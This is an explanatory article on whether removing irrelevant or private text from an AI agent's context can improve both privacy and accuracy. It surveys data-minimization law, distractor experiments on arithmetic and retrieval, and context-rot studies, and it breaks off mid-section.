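# When trimming irrelevant context improves both agent privacy and task performance

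## What an agent's context holds and what trimming could gain

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling a tool such as a web browser or a calendar, reading the result, and choosing its next action. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces an output, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, earlier messages, documents, tool results and stored facts about the user. Agents often take in far more text than a task needs, and some of the surplus is private. Trimming means removing part of the context, or making it less specific, before the model that does the task reads it. Developers trim because surplus text costs money and can make a model less accurate. Privacy researchers and regulators favour trimming because text that is never sent cannot leak. Whether the same trimming can serve both purposes depends on what the surplus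 text contains and at what point on its way to the model it is removed.

### What fills the context, and who receives it

An agent's context grows because the agent works in a loop. Each tool call returns text that is added to the history, and the model rereads the whole history before its next step. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists system instructions, tool descriptions, external data and message history among the things that accumulate this way.

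File contents can take up nearly all of an agent's context. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) measured the context of an agent that compared eight synthetic review documents on organisms used in ageing research. The first request was 1,058 tokens (the words or word fragments that models process). The context grew to 166,043 tokens after the agent had opened four documents, and to 335,279 by the fifth and last turn. File contents made up 96.3% of that final total, and the user's own prompt made up 0.1%. The files were still in the context even though the agent had already taken notes on most of them.

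Those documents contained nothing personal. An agent in an office or a home also reads from other sources. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, lists email accounts, meeting notes, conversations and customer databases. Much of this information concerns people other than the user, who don't know that an agent is reading about them. Many agents also keep a long-term memory, which can include a continuously updated profile of the user.

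Most agents send their context to a model on a remote server, so the model provider is usually the first to receive it. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, describe a trip booking in which the user's agent reads the calendar and hands the booking to a travel company's agent, which passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user typically knows only the first of these parties. Routing services that forward requests to model providers can also inspect prompts and tool data. Every tool call is in effect a partial output to an outsider, as the AEPD puts it, and the user may never see it.

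### Data minimization and contextual integrity

In European law, the case for sending less rests on data minimization. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the GDPR, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) shows how strict "necessary" can be. The French rail company SNCF Connect made customers choose "Mr" or "Ms" when they bought a ticket online. The court found that a title is not objectively indispensable to a transport contract, because the company could address everyone with a generic greeting. The British regulator, the ICO, reads the article as an instruction to identify the minimum data a purpose requires and hold only that much. Holding too little data for the purpose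 also falls short of the principle, because the data must be "adequate". Another difficulty is that what counts as necessary depends on the purpose, and companies tend to define theirs broadly, for instance as "improving services". Kochar and colleagues argue that agents can avoid this problem, because the task the user has set can serve as the purpose.

Whether a task needs a fact does not determine who may receive it. To decide that, privacy researchers often use contextual integrity, the theory that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. "Context" here means a social setting, such as medicine or banking, not a model's input. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, tied adequate protection to two kinds of norm, one governing what information is appropriate to a setting and the other how it may be passed on. Zimmer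 (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates the first with medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary. A full description of a flow names its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Changing only the recipient can make a flow inappropriate, as when a patient rightly gives an insurance number to a clinic but an agent then pastes it into a search engine.

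### Sorting context by need and by privacy

These ideas suggest asking whether the task needs each piece of context and whether that piece is private. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a check-up with her usual dentist next week. The agent has her calendar for that week, a stored profile with her home address and insurance number, and the clinic's booking page, whose form has fields for a name, a time and an insurance number.

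| | Private | Not private |
|---|---|---|
| **The task needs it** | Her insurance number; the hours when she is busy | The clinic's free slots; the fields of the form |
| **The task does not need it** | The titles of her other appointments; her home address | The cookie notice; an advertisement for tooth whitening |

Trimming can improve both privacy and task performance only when it removes private material that the task doesn't need. If the calendar shows an oncology follow-up on Tuesday and a job interview on Thursday, deleting those titles reduces the user's exposure without harming the booking, and it may remove a distraction for the model. Performance won't improve if the model was already ignoring the titles. Removing the advertisement might also help the model a little, but it wouldn't affect privacy. Removing the insurance number would reduce the user's exposure but leave the form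 incomplete, and removing the clinic's free slots would make the booking fail without protecting privacy.

The boundaries in the table are less firm than they look. Her address is unnecessary here because the dentist is already chosen, but if she had asked for any dentist nearby, the agent would have needed at least her neighbourhood. A single calendar entry also belongs in two cells, because the agent needs its time but not its title, so it makes more sense to sort details than documents. What the agent needs also changes from step to step. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email, which does not need the recipient's name to check a reply's grammar but does need it to send the reply, a step that requires no analysis of the content.

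Mixed entries need finer treatment than deletion. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) allow each private detail to be redacted ("New York" becomes a location placeholder), abstracted ("a city in the U.S.") or retained. They rank redaction as the most protective and retention as the least, and treat the choice as a formal optimization problem. For the dental booking, a sensible trimmer, meaning whoever or whatever decides what to remove, would redact the address, abstract each calendar entry to "busy" and retain the insurance number.

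Even the number might not have to reach the model. Zhou and colleagues restore the original details in the model's output after it comes back, and software on the user's device could fill in the form the same way. The model would handle only a placeholder marking where the number goes, and the clinic would still receive the real number. Some private details that seem essential to the task can therefore be kept from the model, though replacing a short number with a short placeholder is unlikely to make the model more accurate.

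### Harmless and beneficial trimming

To compare results across experiments, let *S* be the share of tasks an agent completes correctly and *E* be its exposure, for instance the number of private details that reach a given recipient. Trimming is harmless if *E* falls and *S* does not, and beneficial if *E* falls and *S* rises. Beneficial trimming is therefore always harmless, but showing that trimming is harmless does not show that it is beneficial.

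The two findings need different experiments. To show "no worse", an experimenter has to decide in advance how large a loss would count as harm, then test enough tasks to rule it out. A tie in a small trial is weak evidence. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks with its full context and 80 of another 100 with a trimmed one, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 11 percentage points in each direction, so the trial can't rule out a serious loss. Narrowing the interval to two points in each direction would take roughly 3,000 tasks per condition, though running the same tasks both ways usually reduces the number.

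To show that trimming improves performance, an experiment needs tasks on which the agent sometimes fails with its full context. Zhou and colleagues' experiment could show that trimming was harmless, but not that it helped. They tested nine models and kept a medical or legal multiple-choice question only if every model had answered the untrimmed version correctly in all five runs. Accuracy therefore started at 100% and could only hold or drop. This was the right choice for measuring how much a prompt can lose, because any error after trimming pointed to the missing details and not to a hard question. On open-ended prompts, where no single answer is correct, a judge model gave a pass or a fail based on whether trimming had made the reply worse, so an improved reply earned the same pass as an equal one.

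A rise in accuracy after trimming doesn't show which of the removed text had been hurting performance. If a trimmer removes a cookie notice, an advertisement and an oncology appointment together, exposure of private information falls and the agent may do better, but the whole improvement could come from removing the advertisement. Trimming would then have improved both privacy and performance, without showing that the private text had done any harm to performance. To test that, the experimenter needs another condition that removes only the private text the task doesn't need, and ideally a third that removes the same amount of neutral text.

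Models become less accurate as their input grows, an effect called context rot. But a home address and an insurance number come to perhaps a few dozen tokens, or about a hundredth of one percent of a context the size of Isabella He's, so the reduction in length cannot plausibly explain any benefit from removing them. Trimming private material is more likely to improve performance when the material is bulky, such as whole mail threads, or when it includes small details that the agent could confuse with the right answer. For example, an expired insurance number in an old email is private, useless for the booking, and easy to copy into the form by mistake.

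### Where the trimming happens

A given deletion helps the model equally wherever it happens, as long as it happens before the model reads the text for that step. But it protects the user's privacy only against parties that have not yet received the text. If software on the user's own device removes the oncology appointment, neither the provider nor any later recipient gets it. Zhou and colleagues favor trimming on the device, arguing that it guards against several later dangers at once, including data breaches and memorization during training.

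Many of the trimming tools that developers use act later in the process. Anthropic's *Context editing*, the documentation for one such tool, describes how the company's servers clear old tool results from long conversations. By default, clearing starts once the input passes 100,000 tokens and leaves the three most recent tool uses in place. The servers do this before the prompt reaches the model, so the model reads a shorter text. However, the developer's application keeps the full history and continues to send it, so the user's exposure to the provider does not change.

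Running the trimming tool on the developer's side does not necessarily improve privacy. Anthropic also offers software that runs in the developer's application and performs compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. But the software sends the history to Claude to be summarized, so the remote model still reads all of it. Sub-agents raise the same problem. In the arrangement Anthropic recommends for large research tasks, a helper agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. This gives the lead agent a clean context, but if both agents run on the same company's models, that company still receives everything.

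Recipients also tend to keep text for a while after they receive it. In October 2026 Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products and found that even chat modes marketed as temporary kept data for a set time: 24 hours for Perplexity's incognito threads, 72 hours for Gemini's temporary chats, and 30 days for Claude's incognito chats. Google keeps all prompts and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect policy violations. The AEPD recommends that components such as language models keep no record of the content they process, which would shorten the exposure, though the user would still be relying on the recipient's conduct.

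Late trimming still has some privacy benefit. Once the calendar titles are removed from the history, the model can no longer copy them into the notes field of the clinic's form, so the clinic is less likely to learn of the oncology appointment, even though the model provider already has. Anyone claiming that trimming reduced exposure therefore has to specify which recipient they mean.

Early trimming requires deciding what to remove before anyone knows what later steps will need. A program that deletes the home address at the start will be missing required information if the clinic's next page has a compulsory address field. Kochar and colleagues count this among the open problems of minimization for agents, because it is hard to grant an agent only the access it needs when its exact requirements are unknown at the start, at least without repeatedly interrupting the user. One partial solution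 is to fetch less data. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that must find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the list, which includes the names of all the other guests, or it could ask the organizer about that one person. The dental agent could likewise check the calendar only for whether Tuesday at ten is free, so that the title of the appointment at eleven never enters its context.

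## Experiments that add irrelevant statements to a prompt

Researchers test whether irrelevant text harms a model's performance by taking a question the model can usually answer, adding an irrelevant statement, and asking again. The question, the model and the correct answer stay the same, so a consistent fall in accuracy must come from the added statement. Trimming could at most recover the lost accuracy here, since a perfect trimmer would only restore the original prompt.

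These experiments establish cause and effect, but they do not show how often real prompts contain harmful distractors, because researchers write the distractors themselves and often choose ones that are likely to distract the model. They also do not measure privacy. The distractors concern invented people, supermarkets or computers, and a stored home address might not affect a model in the same way. Testing this requires experiments that use a user's own stored memories as distractors.

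### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school arithmetic problems, and added one irrelevant sentence to each. The sentences came from templates that varied in topic, in whether the person named was connected to a character in the problem, and in whether the number was similar in size to the problem's numbers. One off-topic template gave somebody's shoe size. Combining these properties produced 58,052 problems, called GSM-IC, and the researchers tested models on a sample of 4,000.

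In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost $8 and last two months each, so she spends $48 in a year. The experiment added a sentence saying that Maria's neighbor buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. Given this version, Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, answered $96, as if each bar lasted one month. It used no number from the added sentence but still ignored how long the soap lasts. With a different prompting method, it used the ten months from the neighbor's sentence and answered $960.

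With chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt includes a worked example with its steps written out, Codex's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% when an irrelevant sentence was added. Codex solved only 6% of the original problems no matter which sentence was added. On-topic sentences lowered accuracy the most, to 63.1%, compared with 80.7% for off-topic ones. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence was linked to one of the problem's characters (68.3%) than when it wasn't (76.6%). The size of the number in the added sentence mattered less.

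Part of the overall drop may have little to do with the added sentences being irrelevant. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, so Codex started at 95%, compared with about 60% on the wider set. If problems are chosen because a model solved them in one wording, any change of wording is likely to cause some losses. The gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences is stronger evidence, because both kinds were added to the same problems.

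Two remedies improved accuracy without removing any text. Sampling 20 answers and taking the most common one raised accuracy to 88.1%, and for 99.7% of problems at least one of the 20 was correct. Adding "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt raised accuracy to 77.8%. Neither made the model dependable. With voting, it solved only 30% of the original problems under every added sentence, and with the instruction only 15%. Neither remedy reduces exposure, because the model still receives all of the text.

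### Statements that look like part of the problem

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 Apple study by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, made the added text harder to dismiss by using "no-operation" statements, which sound relevant but call for no calculation. In its best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Oliver has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

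Every strong model in the study lost accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, the reasoning model o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80.7% to 18.0%. In another test, the prompt included eight correctly solved versions of the same question without the extra statement. The stronger models in that test still did not recover, although some weaker ones improved markedly.

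Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally. A milder explanation is that the sentences in a school problem are usually there for a reason. One of their questions asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a careful person might subtract the donations too. The loss of accuracy is real under either explanation, but the milder one makes it less certain that the result carries over to agents, because nobody expects every line of a mailbox to matter to the task.

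The Apple test could not separate the effect of a misleading meaning from that of an extra clause or number. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) rebuilt the test with the missing controls. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95.0% of the plain problems, 94.1% with a neutral clause without digits, 89.8% with a neutral clause containing the same numbers as the misleading one, and 78.0% with the misleading clause. The neutral clause without digits barely lowered accuracy, the one with numbers lowered it by about five points, and a meaning that suggested a calculation lowered it by about twelve more. The conditions ranked in the same order for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers picked misleading clauses that were plausible enough to distract, so an average irrelevant sentence would probably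 have a smaller effect than the 12-point drop.

Qu and Gomes also found where in the model the misleading clause causes the error. They ran the model on the misleading version of a problem and replaced its internal representation of the question with the one from the neutral version. Doing this before layer 22 of the model's 80 layers fully restored support for the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Between those layers, the model selects which operations to perform, after it has removed names and story details and before it fills in the numbers. In the kiwi problem, the mistaken choice to subtract would be made in those layers, and later layers would then do the subtraction correctly.

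Other work from 2026 also suggests that the similarity of irrelevant text to the task matters more than its amount. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models wrote longer chains of reasoning and became less accurate as distractors grew more similar to the question, but longer distractors did not lengthen the output. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that added content did the most harm when it competed with the target, and that the effect of adding more distractors varied by task. In the dental booking, the expired insurance number would compete in this way, while the titles of unrelated calendar entries are closer to neutral filler.

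### More distractors and deeper problems

An agent's context usually holds many irrelevant statements, and its tasks take several steps. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of irrelevant statements and the number of steps separately. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, generates each problem from a graph in which nodes are quantities and arrows show which quantities depend on others. A program first fixes the chain of calculations that leads to the answer, then attaches quantities outside that chain and turns the whole graph into sentences.

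In one such problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question asks for the number of Meat Markets. One distractor gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus. Another defines the Arts Campus's Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of all three quantities in the solution. It refers to everything the model needs and contributes nothing. (The benchmark counts modulo 5 to keep numbers small, so it records the answer, 16, as 1.)

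Yang and colleagues tested six models with one to fifteen distractors on problems of two to five steps, using 100 problems for each combination. Their main measure, step accuracy, gives credit only if every equation in the written solution is correct and uses quantities the model has already defined. At five steps, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. With 100 problems per setting, the margin of error on Grok's 24-point fall is about 12 points, so its accuracy clearly fell, but the size of the drop is approximate. Accuracy on the final answer alone stayed relatively high, which they attribute to the strict solution format the models learned from the worked examples.

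Deeper problems suffered more. The researchers describe the pattern with a power law, in which the error rate *E* grows with the number of distractors *m*:

*E* ∝ *m*^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent δ rose from about 0.11 on two-step problems to about 0.49 on five-step problems. By the formula, doubling the number of distractors would multiply errors by 1.08 on the two-step problems and by 1.40 on the five-step ones. But the formula cannot hold over the whole range if *E* is the complement of step accuracy. If the error rate is 57% with one distractor, an exponent of 0.49 predicts a rate above 200% with fifteen, while the two reported end points imply an exponent of about 0.13. The exponents therefore suggest that the curves steepen with depth, but they are not a reliable way to predict losses.

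Much of the steepening comes from compounding errors. At each step the model has to pick the right quantities out of everything in the prompt, and one wrong choice spoils the solution. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a solution of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Grok's 43% at five steps then corresponds to about 84% per step, and its 19% to about 72%. That per-step decline cuts success over five steps by more than half, but over two steps it would cut success by little more than a quarter, from 71% to 51%.

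Real steps depend on one another, which probably makes the problem worse. A wrong quantity chosen early feeds into later equations. Many of GSM-DC's distractors also depend on quantities in the solution, so a correct intermediate result can make an irrelevant calculation possible. Risk accumulates similarly for an agent that rereads irrelevant text before every action, but unlike a model writing out one solution, the agent may get an error message and be able to recover.

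Irrelevant statements do not always reduce accuracy more on longer problems. In GSM-IC, which adds one irrelevant sentence to each problem, Codex scored 81.5% on longer problems and 74.9% on shorter ones when the prompt taught it to break a problem into smaller questions first. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, it scored slightly lower on the longer problems.

Distractibility also depends on training. Yang and colleagues trained the very small model Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 generated problems. When the training problems contained no distractors, the model reached 82.0% step accuracy on clean test problems but only 35.9% on problems with distractors. Training on problems with many distractors raised accuracy on problems with distractors to 78.0% and left accuracy on clean problems at 82.3%. The gain was much smaller on problems with more steps than any in training, from 13.2% to 18.6%.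 The distractors affected arithmetic as well as the choice of quantities. On problems with distractors, the model trained without them followed the right path 41.3% of the time, so in about 5% of problems it chose the right quantities but still got the arithmetic wrong.

Some newer models stay accurate despite large amounts of irrelevant text. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to a logical deduction that always took four steps. Most of the open-weight models it tested (models whose parameters anyone can download) stayed stable with 32 irrelevant rules. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B still had perfect scores with 128, so trimming could not have improved their accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 14B had dropped to 65% with 64. Neither size nor training for reasoning reliably predicted which models would stay accurate.

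### How an irrelevant sentence weakens the right answer

A model can misuse a stray number or a suggestive clause, but it is less obvious why a sentence with no connection to the question should do any harm. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Intrusion Pathway* with a very simple task, in which a model completes "The capital of Germany is". They placed different texts before the question and measured the change in the score of "Berlin". The score is a logit, the raw number a model assigns to each candidate for the next token before converting those numbers into probabilities.

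| Kind of context | Text placed before the question | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden: gives the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual: gives a rival answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related: gives the same fact about something else | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant, shorter | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
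| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| Random: a stray word | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

If all other scores stayed the same, a drop of 2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" by a factor of ten. The longer sentence about computers lowered the score nearly as much as the false statement about Munich did. The sentence about Paris raised the score because it gave an example of the kind of answer wanted. A trimmer that deleted everything the question did not strictly need would remove this helpful sentence along with the harmful ones.

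The effect in the Berlin example is larger than average. Across the full set of factual questions, short irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's score by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five models and raised it by 0.5 in the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B. Unrelated Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens lowered it in all five, by 0.5 to 1.9. The damage stopped growing once the added text reached about 50 tokens. The researchers' standard procedure was also to use the most damaging sentence for each question. When they drew sentences at random instead, the internal pattern was the same, but the size of the damage differed.

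#### From the added sentence to the answer position

Language models of this type keep a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the prompt and update it layer by layer. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. Feed-forward layers add information at a single position, such as facts associated with a name. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, here the word "is", so the sentence about computers can affect the answer only by changing that vector.

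Kukreja and colleagues first found that the added sentence does not disrupt what the model retrieves about Germany. The feed-forward layers add associations to "Germany" just as they do without it, but they also add associations to "Computers".

Some attention heads then copy content from the added sentence to the last position. The researchers call this parroting because it happens even when nothing in the prompt cues the repetition. To show that the heads copy the words themselves, the researchers replaced the content a head read at one position while holding its attention fixed, and the head's output shifted toward the new word. Removing an earlier cue reduced the copying to between 7% and 26% of its former strength. The last position can also receive several words at once, as a blend.

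In the middle layers, other heads attend selectively to words that could answer the question. They gave unrelated text about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer in a matching sentence. This selectivity does not stop the sentence about computers from affecting the answer, because other heads have already moved information from it to the last position.

#### Intrusion heads

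To find the components most closely tied to the loss, the researchers gave every attention head an intrusion score. For one question, the score of a head *h* is

*a* × max(0, *D*₀ − *D*₁)

where *a* is the share of its attention that goes from the last position to the irrelevant text, *D*₀ is its direct contribution to the right answer's score without that text, and *D*₁ is the same contribution with it. The final score averages this over many questions. A head ranks high if it attends to the irrelevant text and also supports the right answer less than before. The top-ranking heads are the intrusion heads, and in most of the models they lie mainly in the last third of the layers.

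When the sentence about computers appears, these heads shift some of their attention to it, and their output favours "Computers" and related words more. The researchers split each head's output into the part from the added sentence and the part from everything else. Most of the loss in the score of "Berlin" came from the second part, because the question's own words and the last position contributed less support. The part from the added sentence had almost no direct effect on that score.

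The copying heads do not seem to trigger this loss. When the researchers removed the copying heads' influence on the intrusion heads' attention, that attention barely changed. The intrusion heads appear to read the irrelevant sentence directly, so the damage does not simply pass from the copying heads to the intrusion heads.

#### Two repairs

If the intrusion heads cause part of the loss, stopping them from attending to the surplus text should restore some accuracy. Kukreja and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the context in about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, which shifted those heads' attention to the remaining tokens. They chose the heads once, using factual questions, and excluded those the model relies on to retrieve useful evidence. They then applied the same mask to GSM-IC, GSM-DC and two sets of reading questions, HotpotQA (Wikipedia passages)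 and PubMedQA (medical abstracts).

The mask recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. On GSM-IC, irrelevant sentences lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66% to 38%, and the mask raised it to 51%. Masking twenty heads, including some that also retrieve evidence, recovered only about 30% of the loss. The results were uneven. On PubMedQA, the mask recovered 63% of the loss in the main comparison but 45% over the settings where the researchers had results for every repair. In one of those settings, an irrelevant abstract had slightly improved Pythia-6.9B's accuracy, and the mask then lowered it by nine points.

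The other repair replaced the entire vector at the last position, in one late layer, with the vector from a run on the same question without the distractors. This recovered 97.6% of the loss on average, so nearly all of the damage is reversible at that single point. The researchers call this repair an oracle because it requires the clean prompt, which a user with a cluttered prompt does not have. A user who had the clean prompt could just send it to the model, which is what trimming tries to achieve. The mask needs no clean prompt, but it requires access to the model's internals, cannot distinguish relevant context from irrelevant, and, like the oracle, does not reduce exposure.

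The work on circuits used five older open models of modest size, GPT-2 XL from 2019 and four with about seven or eight billion parameters each. The oracle repair also worked on GSM-IC in three models of 32 to 72 billion parameters, but the researchers reported no results for the ten-head mask in those larger models. Outside researchers can add irrelevant sentences to the prompts of today's leading closed models and count the errors, but they cannot check those models for intrusion heads without access to the parameters.

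## Experiments that separate length from competing content

In ordinary use, as an agent opens more files, its context grows longer and also includes more text that could supply a wrong answer. A drop in accuracy on long inputs is therefore not enough to show whether the cause is length or competing content, meaning text that resembles the needed evidence or offers a rival answer. The cause affects which text is worth trimming to improve accuracy. If length itself lowers accuracy, deleting text helps in proportion to its size, and a stored address or diagnosis is too short to make a difference. If competing content is the cause, deleting one line could help a great deal, while deleting ten thousand neutral lines might do nothing.

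### Position, length and the name "context rot"

The best-known early result comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to different places in the prompt. Models did worst when it was near the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance could drop by more than 20% as the position changed, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. Moving a document does not change the length of the prompt, so length alone could not explain the drop.

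The term "context rot" became popular two years later with the company Chroma's report *Context Rot* (2025). Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that all of them became less reliable as the input grew. Chroma sells software that retrieves relevant passages from large collections, so it benefits if developers conclude that they shouldn't put everything into the prompt. But it published its code and data, so others can check the results.

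Most of Chroma's experiments extend the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find one sentence (the needle) in a long stretch of other text. The usual version is easy because the question repeats words from the needle. Hong and colleagues wrote eight needles per topic, with wording that ranged from close to the question's to quite far from it. On short inputs, the better models could match all of them to the question. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for needles worded less like the question. The researchers also tried 11 positions for the needle and saw no notable effect, so the decline they measured differs from the one in *Lost in the Middle*.

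The researchers attribute the decline mainly to input size because they kept the needle and the question fixed and varied only the amount of surrounding text. However, one haystack consisted of essays by the investor Paul Graham, and they deliberately wrote needles about writing advice because it was a common theme in those essays. They checked that no essay contained another answer to the question, but each added essay could still bring more advice about writing, so the amount of similar text could increase along with length.

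All 18 models also found the needle more easily when Hong and colleagues shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order. Shuffling changed neither the sentences nor the total length, which suggests that something other than length affects performance. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay, and they do not have an explanation.

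Chroma also tested distractors that a careful reader could reject. The question was what the best writing advice the speaker got from a college classmate was, and the needle was to write every week. The four distractors gave a college professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, a high school classmate's advice, and advice the speaker no longer thought was the best. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others. When the models failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a distractor's advice with confidence.

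The experiment closest to trimming used simulated chat histories. Hong and colleagues took 306 questions about past conversations from LongMemEval, a test of chat assistants' memory. Models read either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model family did better on the short version. Reasoning before answering improved performance on both versions but did not close the gap. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 had the full history and was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, it wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates.

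Removing more than 99% of a chat history would also remove most of the private details in it, so this is roughly what beneficial trimming would look like. However, the short prompts came from labels marking which parts held the answer, plus corrections by hand, and a real trimmer would have to find those parts without such help. The result is an upper bound on the gain from trimming these histories, and it doesn't show whether the gain came from removing 112,700 tokens or from removing a few confusing passages among them.

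### Losses when the model can recite the evidence

A model may fail on a long input because it cannot find the evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out that explanation in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took problems that models solve well in short form, split each into evidence and question, and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. They put the evidence in one block at the very beginning, where models find it most easily.

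The problems came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and a synthetic task in which the model read the values of 50 variables and added three of them. In a separate run, Du and colleagues asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only word-perfect copies as correct. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, the same number as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Across the tasks, they report losses of 13.9% to 85% despite perfect retrieval.

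Much of the loss appeared early. Within the first 7,000 of the 128,000 tokens that Llama officially supports, its accuracy on the addition task fell by 59% from a baseline of 96%, while its recitation score fell by only 8%.

The recitation test is strict about copying, but it shows only that the model can find the evidence when the prompt asks for a copy. It doesn't show that the model used the evidence while solving the problem, because reciting and solving were separate runs. In one of the paper's examples, a problem sets *x*₁ to 100, *x*₂ equal to *x*₁, and *x*₃ equal to *x*₂ + 46. After 25,000 spaces were inserted, the model correctly wrote that *x*₂ equals 100, but three lines later it failed to use that value and refused to answer, saying it lacked the value of *x*₂.

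Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. The two open models they studied closely, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, usually did better than with essays but still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens. Llama lost 48% on the addition task. To remove the effect of distance, Du and colleagues then moved the evidence to the end of the prompt, next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%.

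Larger models from the main laboratories were much steadier. With 30,000 blank tokens between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added up the variables without an error. GPT-4o lost seven points on GSM8K and one on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 lost about four points on MMLU but gained six on GSM8K. That gain is hard to explain by any theory of length, which suggests that differences of a few points in these results should be treated with some caution.

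In their last test of length, Du and colleagues masked all the filler instead of replacing it with blank space, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. They kept the original position numbers, which left a gap in the numbering between the two. Accuracy still fell. At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 50 points on the addition task, about 20 on GSM8K and 21 on MMLU, while Mistral lost between about 8 and 34 points. The researchers concluded that length alone reduces accuracy, even with no distraction present.

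Their remedy is a form of trimming in which the model first recites the relevant evidence from the long prompt, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. On a harder set of document questions, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by two to four points at most lengths. Reciting also raised Mistral's accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove, so shortening does not account for all of its gain. The method keeps nothing private from the model provider, because the model has to read the full text to recite from it.

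### Neutral filler and rival answers

A year later, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about retrieval. Liu hides a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt that ends by asking for the river's code. Each comparison keeps the total length and the position of that sentence fixed and changes only the surrounding text. That text is either neutral (random numbers, random words, or one repeated sentence) or competing (more sentences of the same form, each giving a code for a noun drawn at random from a list of 51).

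With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 100% of the time at every length up to 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences in the same places, it answered correctly 11% to 21% of the time between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Neutral filler also had no effect on three of the other four models at lengths up to 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, had fallen to 91% accuracy by 2,000 tokens.

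Liu also measured a loss for each prompt:

Δ = log(*p*₀ / *p*)

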